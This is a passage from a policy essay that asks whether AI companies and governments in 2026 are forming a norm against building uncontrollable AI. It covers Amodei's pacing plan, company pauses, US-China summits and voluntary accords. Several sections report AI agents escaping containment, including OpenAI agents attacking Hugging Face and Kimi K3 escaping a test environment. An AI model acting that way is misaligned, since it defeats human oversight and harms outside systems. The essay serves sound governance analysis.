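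In Finnemore and Sikkink's terms, this looks like the start of a cascade, but important companies stayed out. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said that each laboratory already had the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most AI chips, said that market forces were enough and "we don't need any new laws" (Huamani, 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*). Zuckerberg objected to coordination but did not defend building a system that people could not control.

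The executives who agreed may also have wanted to avoid stricter rules, since Congress was threatening to act and the midterm elections were 51 days away. Experts interviewed for PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) thought the two companies wanted to set the terms of their own regulation. The biologists of 1974 also hoped to govern themselves, and their moratorium held. A promise made for selfish reasons can therefore still have value, but it might lapse once the political pressure eases.

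### Amodei's plan and the ladder with China

Amodei's plan has three steps. Companies give outside evaluators lasting access, companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and democratic governments then try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. For the last step he described four possible agreements, which Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, list from easiest to hardest:

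1. a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons
2. testing of models before release, perhaps through a global standards body
3. a speed limit on recursive self-improvement
4. "full pacing", or even a pause, in which governments substantially limit the overall rate of progress

The first is a norm against use, and governments could adopt it without giving up any system they want to build. The third comes closest to a norm against uncontrollable AI. Amodei argues that slowing self-improvement from extremely fast to only somewhat fast "gives up relatively little strategic advantage", and compares such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers. Inspectors and satellites could count missiles, but there is no agreed unit for measuring self-improvement. He also wants the US government to keep advanced chips from China, which China's commerce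 ministry took as proof that the United States was seeking technological hegemony.

Amodei's view of a full pause has not been entirely steady. In November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. A week later he said he would support a pause if it were verifiable and China joined it (Betz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*). The two statements are compatible if he thinks these conditions are very unlikely to be met. Such statements are weaker evidence of the companies' intentions than what the companies have given up without waiting for anyone else.

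### What the companies gave up

Both Anthropic and OpenAI kept the promise about evaluators. In October Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to its own staff's, and in November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. This should make some breaches easier to discover, but it does little to penalise companies for them. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors that governments place inside banks, but Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that banks listen to supervisors because the government can punish them severely.

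OpenAI also paused some of its work several times. Altman said that the Hugging Face incident forced the company to stop training for a while. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that OpenAI slowed development of its new model, Astra, in August because of cybersecurity concerns. That month it also announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning. OpenAI disclosed in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. These pauses were expensive because they left chips idle. But most of them followed a particular failure or risk, and work resumed once OpenAI had improved its safeguards, so they don't show that the company thought it was wrong to build these models.

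Anthropic delayed training its next model without an incident prompting it to. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. He said the delay of at least six weeks would give Anthropic time to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how well the model's behaviour matches what people intend. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that he would extend the delay if safety had not improved enough by January. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

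In the same essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes this as an experiment and a first step towards a speed limit. Amodei also proposes a law requiring every company to wait 60 to 90 days, a period that a government agency could extend.

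The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how much time each of these measures would gain. The table gives the median estimates from *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026).

| Measure | Who has adopted it | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Postponing one pretraining run by six weeks | Anthropic | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait after each frontier model | Anthropic, as an experiment | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research, 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
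| 60–90 day wait | Nobody yet | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months |

The six-week postponement achieves so little in this model because research continues in the meantime, so the run can use six more weeks of improved methods when it starts. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the resulting delay, and all the figures are very uncertain. They are also based on the company applying the waiting periods throughout the period of rapid progress, whereas Anthropic has promised only an experiment.

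### Conduct that points the other way

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. It had always reserved the right to revise the policy, particularly if rivals did not make similar promises, and they mostly had not. But a promise that lapses because others do not share it offers little protection against a race. In September 2026, Amodei was asking the whole industry to slow down.

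METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping with the research. To return to the earlier pace, Anthropic would have to halve its current rate of progress. Stopping all research for six weeks a year would reduce that rate by about 12 percent, and the company has postponed only one part of its research.

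Anthropic and OpenAI also had a financial reason to keep developing AI, because both planned to sell shares to the public. Karpf noted in September that Amodei was very worried about AI but not worried enough to delay Anthropic's initial public offering. The offering went ahead on 19 November and raised $81 billion, the most ever raised in an initial public offering. OpenAI postponed its own. This is a more costly way to show concern than publishing an essay, though a company can also have financial reasons to wait.

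Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day Amodei announced the six-week delay. Other news may have caused the rise, but investors did not treat the delay as a disaster. That is encouraging if it means a company can be somewhat cautious without scaring off investors, but it is also a reason to doubt that Anthropic gave up much. By contrast, AI shares had fallen in September, when an industry-wide slowdown seemed possible.

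### Too little, a cartel, or an excuse to wait

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thinks Anthropic's offer to wait 14 days per model generation is absurdly small. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares it to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. If a system nobody can stop is six generations away, the waits would add up to 84 days. He thinks a company that might destroy the world should stop unconditionally.

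Amodei argues that a company that stops alone only hands the lead to others. American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so he considers even six weeks substantial. He also says that if democracies slow down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects will overtake them.

This is a serious objection to stopping alone, but it is also a problem for Amodei's own plan. In September he wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. He estimates that America usually leads China by 6 to 12 months, so even if American companies used all of that lead, they would gain at most a year. The 60 to 90 day wait would add 12 to 18 months by Häggström's simple arithmetic, but Lifland's model suggests less than half of that, presumably because companies would keep working with their older AI models during each wait. By Amodei's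 standard, pacing therefore needs either China's cooperation or a longer American lead. He hopes that chip controls will preserve the lead, but they also make cooperation harder.

Lifland and his colleagues want AI companies to pause research on more capable AI as soon as possible, before negotiations on a slowdown begin, partly to show China that the United States is serious. If China refused to slow down, American development would resume, as slowly as possible without losing to China. Because a pause is expensive, it would give China more reason to believe the United States is serious than an essay would. But China could use the time to catch up, as the Soviet Union used the first halt in nuclear testing to prepare new tests.

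Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objects that a handful of powerful laboratories in one country would set standards and limits on the pace of development for everyone, protected by a waiver from antitrust law, which normally forbids competitors to limit output together. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya similarly accused Amodei of trying to concentrate power in Anthropic. Gomez, Palihapitiya and Amodei all have commercial interests in AI, and an agreement between leading companies to slow down could keep smaller rivals behind.

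Altman replied in part that OpenAI did not need a law or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported deliberate pacing but wanted other countries, academics and the wider industry to help control it. Neither side mentioned that an unwritten norm, under which each laboratory refuses to build uncontrollable AI because it expects the others to refuse, might not require an antitrust waiver. American antitrust law mainly forbids agreements between competitors and generally allows companies to make similar decisions independently. A detailed schedule for slowing down probably would require a waiver. A flat prohibition is also harder to use against small competitors, because it would not stop them from catching up with safer systems.

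David Sacks, a former Trump official, asked why the companies were waiting for the government. On the evening the September essay came out, he dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down voluntarily. If they did not, he wrote, people would know it was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to shape rules in their own favour.

The two companies have partly met this challenge, since the evaluators, the pauses and the 14-day wait all came before any law required them. But Anthropic reserves the 60 to 90 day wait for a law that also binds its rivals. We would expect this in an assurance game, so it does not prove bad faith. Still, it suggests that voluntary steps will stay small while each company doubts that the others will cooperate.

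Amodei thinks companies can influence one another without a law. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in that practice. This would be a useful way to spread a norm among AI researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but suspects that some candidates name whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear. He also argues that Anthropic pushes its rivals to race by racing to stay ahead of them, and that its own best practices are still far from adequate.

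### Pacing is not a prohibition

The executives' agreement of September 2026 concerned the pace of AI development, so it does not establish a norm against building uncontrollable AI. Altman said that progress would remain rapid but should be "slower than it otherwise could be". Nobody can check that, since nobody can observe how fast a company would otherwise have gone. Pacing is also a matter of degree, and Schelling would expect rivals to have trouble settling on any one amount, such as 14 days, six weeks or 90 days, without talking.

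Amodei's proposals may contain a prohibition, however. In a passage Häggström quotes, Amodei calls "full" recursive self-improvement, with no human intervention or understanding, "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do". This statement identifies an act and who must refrain from it, as Jurkovich's definition of a norm requires, and it resembles the first Beijing red line. The waiting period is meant to give the prohibition a boundary that evaluators can check. But Anthropic decides which of its models advance the frontier, and a series of small improvements might never trigger the wait.

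The evidence for the four signs of a norm is mixed. Companies have abstained from some things to their own disadvantage, but the disadvantages have been small and the abstention temporary. No company has openly given up a system that it could have built and that it believed people could not control.

There is more evidence of companies making excuses. Anthropic explained at length why it had weakened its pause commitment, and Altman presented the Hugging Face incident as a shock and a reason to change course. Nobody at OpenAI defended the agents' behaviour as acceptable. This suggests that companies already share an expectation that their systems should stay under human control. It is weaker evidence of an expectation against building uncontrollable AI, because OpenAI was apologising for something it never meant to happen. Amodei also says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it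 could not build AI safely. He accepts the rule but denies that it applies yet, as a sincere but mistaken company would.

Condemnation has come mostly from people outside the companies or leaving them, such as Coxon. Executives have been gentler with one another. Amodei wrote that every company should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it, and mentioned that Anthropic had had similar, milder incidents. This is probably a good way to get rivals to cooperate, and it is honest about Anthropic's record. But if every company treats a loss of control as a shared misfortune, no company faces consequences for it.

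The last sign, that people no longer discuss the forbidden option, is absent. In September Amodei wrote that companies must pursue recursive self-improvement "very carefully, if at all", so it is still an option. But the burden of proof has begun to shift to developers. In 2023 the people asking for a pause had to show why a company should stop. OpenAI now requires its researchers to make a safety case, an argument from evidence that a model is safe enough, before it moves the model from research to use by its staff or the public. OpenAI still judges whether its own case is good enough.

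## What governments have said and done about AI

At a summit in Lima in November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. They signed no treaty and arranged no inspections. Each government reported the agreement in its own account of the meeting. The agreement is a small example of an uncodified norm on AI, and it came from the two governments whose support a norm against uncontrollable AI would need most.

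The Lima understanding was probably easy to reach because neither leader wanted to do what it forbids. Hardly any head of state would give a machine the power to start a nuclear war. In the 1980s Soviet designers considered a system that would retaliate automatically if an attack killed the country's leaders, but the version they built, called Perimeter, left the decision to launch to officers in a bunker. Goldsmith and Posner would call the Lima understanding a coincidence of interest. It also restricts only one use of AI, so either country can still let AI interpret radar signals and recommend a response. A president with ten minutes to decide might just follow the recommendation.

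### From "hoax" to "joint guardrails"

Xi and President Trump met three times in 2026 and discussed AI each time. In Beijing in May, they agreed to start an official dialogue on it, according to Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy. But on 14 September, two days after Amodei had called for a slower pace, Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press (*Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026).

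Ten days later Xi visited the White House. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that he urged safeguards while Trump resisted curbs. The summit ended without a formal agreement on AI (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*, 2026). But on 26 September both governments announced that they would hold an AI dialogue in November and set up a channel for AI-related incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) describes these as incremental steps at a summit with no major breakthroughs.

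The incident channel could still be useful. In July, OpenAI's escaped agents attacked Hugging Face. If they had attacked a Chinese bank, Beijing might have taken it for an American cyberattack, and a quick call could have prevented retaliation. The channel could also make breaches of a norm more visible if each government reported its own companies' failures. Xinhua's short announcement, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), does not define an incident or require either side to report one.

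The United States and China used different names for their dialogue. Xinhua called it a dialogue on artificial intelligence, while the White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Three days later Trump ordered federal agencies to do so.

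How American officials use the word "superintelligence" matters because "no superintelligence" is one of the simplest limits that rivals could settle on. If officials use the word for every chatbot, they will need a different word for the systems people fear.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Xi repeated his call for human control. Trump told the assembled leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). But the next day he said he and Xi "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails". *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) collects these statements and notes that China's own record of the meeting is short and adds little detail. The two leaders also discussed superintelligence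 without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was slightly more specific, saying the two sides agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. This covers more decisions than the Lima understanding but is a weaker requirement, since a person can be involved in a decision without controlling it. The guardrails are too vague to restrain anyone. Schelling's players could coordinate because they could picture the same river, but nobody outside the room knows what Trump and Xi had in mind, or whether they meant the same thing. Still, Trump also said of superintelligence that "it may be too super", which is different from calling the danger a hoax.

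### The White House accord

Between the two summits, Trump turned to the companies. On 29 September he and leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers of control:

1. Companies monitor what their most advanced models can do and how well they are aligned, during both training and use. They also make sure that the models do not break into other systems in unintended ways.
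2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the whole arrangement.

The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories accepted that writing the measures into law might eventually make sense. Amodei said the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

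"Morally binding" is close to a definition of an unwritten norm's force, and the accord has the three parts that Jurkovich looks for: an obligation, actors who bear it and fairly specific acts. Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang also signed it, though neither had joined the call for a slower pace. They may have signed because the accord covers how companies supervise their work and doesn't call for a slowdown. If an outside evaluator found that a new model could defeat every attempt to shut it down, the company would have to fix the problem but wouldn't have to stop training the model.

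Earlier promises went further. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments persuaded 16 companies, including China's Zhipu, to set limits on the risks they would accept. The companies promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those limits. This is a conditional norm against building, but it is weakened because each company chooses its own limits and judges whether it has exceeded them.

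### The range of Chinese views

At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi said that AI should "always remain under human control". Chen Zhimin (2026), in *中国引领人工智能全球治理的三重路径*, an article in the Communist Party's newspaper, quotes the next part of the passage, where Xi called on countries to oppose stretching the idea of national security in AI and putting one country's security above that of others. He did not name the United States, but Chinese officials often describe American chip controls this way. Xi therefore wants both human control and fewer restrictions on China, while Washington has offered to discuss only human control.

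Chinese regulators were writing about loss of control well before Xi's speech. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a safety framework from September 2024 said nobody could rule out that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. A version published a year later added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. In May 2026 regulators told developers of AI agents to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. These documents are fairly good evidence that Chinese officials take the risk seriously, because the intended readers were domestic companies more than a foreign audience.

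The bluntest warning appeared in *Qiushi*, the Party's journal of theory, three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Qing Yuan (2026) writes in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints. The author adds that during an "intelligence explosion", AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and could even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, an American expert on Chinese AI policy, calls this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

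The warning is easy to overread. It takes up one sentence in an article that also covers deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and the gap between rich and poor countries. As jacquesthibs notes, some readers may take it as the journal's own view, and the Chinese phrase can also mean a looser "burst" of intelligence. Qing Yuan does not ask anyone to slow down, and blames export controls and exclusive groups of countries for destroying the trust needed for cooperation on military AI and joint risk assessment.

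But a follow-up on *Qiushi*'s website repeated the warning after the Shenzhen meeting, so it was deliberate. Another article published there the same day calls for safety red lines that nobody may cross, but doesn't specify where they should be. It proposes that countries start with the least sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings and disaster relief, which would leave uncontrollable AI until late in the process.

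Other Chinese officials and commentators have been more dismissive. Asked about Amodei's September essay, a Foreign Ministry spokesman criticised "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition". The day before, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, had published an essay on AI's dangers. It did not mention human extinction, according to *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* (Thorbecke, 2026). Chen put threats to social stability first and cyberattacks second.

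The Global Times, a tabloid owned by the Party's newspaper, accused the American companies of using safety to protect their market dominance. In its article *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), one analyst describes the calls for a slowdown as a way to turn a short-term lead into lasting barriers for everyone else. Another argues that large companies can afford audits and tests that would cripple small ones. As evidence, the article lists Anthropic's contracts for computing power, including one worth more than $100 billion to Amazon over ten years, and quotes Sacks, who had made a similar accusation.

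The point about conduct is fair, because a company that expects to slow down would not normally buy so much computing power. But a company can profit from a slowdown that is also justified, so the argument about motives can't show whether the danger is real. The charge makes more sense as a reply to Amodei's whole plan, including its chip controls.

Some Chinese scientists want restraint. In an interview with People's Daily (2026), the computer scientist Zeng Yi said it would be better to slow down slightly and make AI safe than to lead humanity into irreversible danger. He thinks states, especially those with the most advanced technology, have a duty to prevent the blind development of superintelligence while there are no rules for it. These are his own views, but the Chinese Communist Party's official newspaper published them.

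Chinese companies sound different again. Zhipu, which signed the Seoul promises, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the kind of risk that worries Americans, and thought Chinese developers might need to speed up. The moratorium model predicts roughly this response from the country that is behind.

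### The Paris Call and the United Nations

On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that they promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

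Which countries did not sign matters more than how many did. The United States and China had both signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, so by this measure support has narrowed as the commitments have become slightly more specific. The Paris Call still places at least a moral obligation on two of the companies most likely to build a dangerous system, but that obligation does not include refraining from building one.

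Two weeks later António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). His record with deadlines is discouraging. In 2023 he asked governments to agree by 2026 on a ban on weapons that select and kill people without human control, but in November 2026 Qing Yuan wrote that existing international law struggles to restrain autonomous weapons. The more than 200 people who demanded AI red lines by the end of 2026 are also about to see their deadline missed.

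No government appears to have backed a prohibition on superintelligence or uncontrollable AI. Smaller states could campaign for one, as countries without nuclear weapons campaigned against their use. For now, many of these states are more concerned about missing out on the technology, and China's new World AI Cooperation Organization appeals to them by promising access.

### Agreeing on control without agreeing to abstain

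Xi, Trump's negotiators and the accord's signatories all accept, in some form, that people should stay in charge of AI. The table compares what they and others have accepted with what those commitments would stop anyone from building.

| Commitment | Who accepted it | What it asks for | What nobody may build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lima understanding, 2024 | United States, China | Human control over nuclear use | Nothing |
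| Seoul promises, 2024 | 16 companies | Limits on acceptable risk | Models that exceed a company's own limits |
| Washington summit, September 2026 | United States, China | A dialogue and an incident channel | Nothing |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Six American companies | Four layers of control | Nothing |
| Shenzhen guardrails, November 2026 | United States and, by Trump's account, China | Not specified | Not specified |
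| Paris Call, November 2026 | Six countries, ten companies | Outside testing, shared alerts | Nothing |

It is easy to agree on human control because the agreement places no burden on a developer until someone shows that its system is out of control. An American company and a Chinese one can both endorse Xi's sentence and still race each other, because it includes no rule for what to do when they are unsure whether a system is under control.

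Governments could turn the general principle into a prohibition by agreeing, for instance, that nobody may train a system more capable than today's unless outsiders have confirmed that people can still stop it. China already addresses something similar in its rules for agents, where it asks developers to improve their ability to block a misbehaving agent. But a developer that goes from poor to mediocre has complied, because "improve" doesn't set a minimum standard.

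### The four signs, applied to governments

No government is publicly known to have given up an AI capability because people might be unable to control it. The American and Chinese governments have held back their own companies for other reasons. American chip controls reduce American companies' sales, but their purpose is to keep a capability from China. Since 2023 China has required security assessments before companies release many chatbots to the public, partly to control political content. This suggests that Beijing could also make its companies wait if it came to fear loss of control as much as it fears dissent. A government might have cancelled a project in secret, but that would not lead anyone else to expect restraint.

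Governments have not yet had to explain a breach of their own, so there are few excuses to examine. No official in either country defends building a system that people cannot control. The lack of defenders is weaker evidence of a norm here than it is for chemical weapons, because hardly anyone defended uncontrollable AI in the first place.

Condemnation of AI incidents has been selective. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Zhong Yan (2026), in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, a commentary on *Qiushi*'s website, called the incident proof that America's market-led approach pays too little attention to safety, but added that the right response was certainly not to refuse to develop AI. In August a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, escaped from a British test environment. If Chinese commentators criticised Moonshot as sharply as they criticised OpenAI, this would be better evidence of a norm than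 any attack on a rival. Criticism of American companies by American officials would also be better evidence, but the US president responded to the escapes of American agents that summer by praising the industry's "tremendous self-policing".

Governments are becoming more open about pursuing advanced AI. Trump has made "super intelligence" the official name for a technology he wants America to dominate, and Chinese companies discuss self-improving models as an ordinary engineering goal.

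### Whether rivalry rules the norm out

In *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), the journalist Derek Thompson describes an argument he often hears from people in the AI industry. They say America must slow down before someone builds a machine that escapes human control, but that it can't slow down unless China does, and China won't.

Events in 2026 give this argument considerable support. The US government tightened its chip controls just before the Shenzhen meeting, and China's Foreign Ministry treated warnings about the danger as an attack. Each side also has reason to doubt that the other is afraid. Chinese officials heard President Trump call the fear a hoax, and American officials can read Chinese newspapers that describe it as a business strategy. In an assurance game, a player can need near certainty that its rival will hold back before it does the same, and nothing Trump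 or Xi has said justifies that much confidence.

The weak step in the argument is the claim that China won't slow down. Thompson notes that many people who rely on this claim also say they are not experts on China. Neither government has publicly offered the other a mutual halt on any kind of system, so nobody knows how Beijing would answer. China's refusal to let American companies slow it down, while it is under American chip controls, is weak evidence of how it would respond to an offer that bound both countries equally. The argument also treats slowing down as a single decision, but China might reject a limit on the overall pace of AI and still accept a ban on systems that their own operators cannot shut down, since such systems would threaten the Party's authority as much as anyone's.

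The more hopeful view is that a norm between rivals has to begin with contacts like these. Wang Zichen, of the Beijing think tank Center for China and Globalization, said the emphasis on working-level talks and crisis management suggested an effort to make relations outlast the friendship of two leaders. Unofficial talks have lasted longer, with Tsinghua's centre and the Brookings Institution in Washington holding 14 rounds on AI and security since October 2019. Analysts interviewed for ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) also saw a risk shared by the two countries, but expected competition to continue.

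The Cold War offers some support for this view. In June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline, and the partial ban on nuclear tests followed within weeks. But the hotline was meant to prevent accidental war, and it did not stop either side from building bombs. A similar agreement would not be enough for uncontrollable AI, because it would not stop anyone from building it.

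A channel also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers and China declined. If an AI system escaped from a laboratory in either country, that country's government would have to decide within hours whether to tell its main rival. A government that reported the escape before anyone else noticed would be accepting a real disadvantage to help keep AI under human control, and would give its rival much more reason to trust it than another joint statement would.
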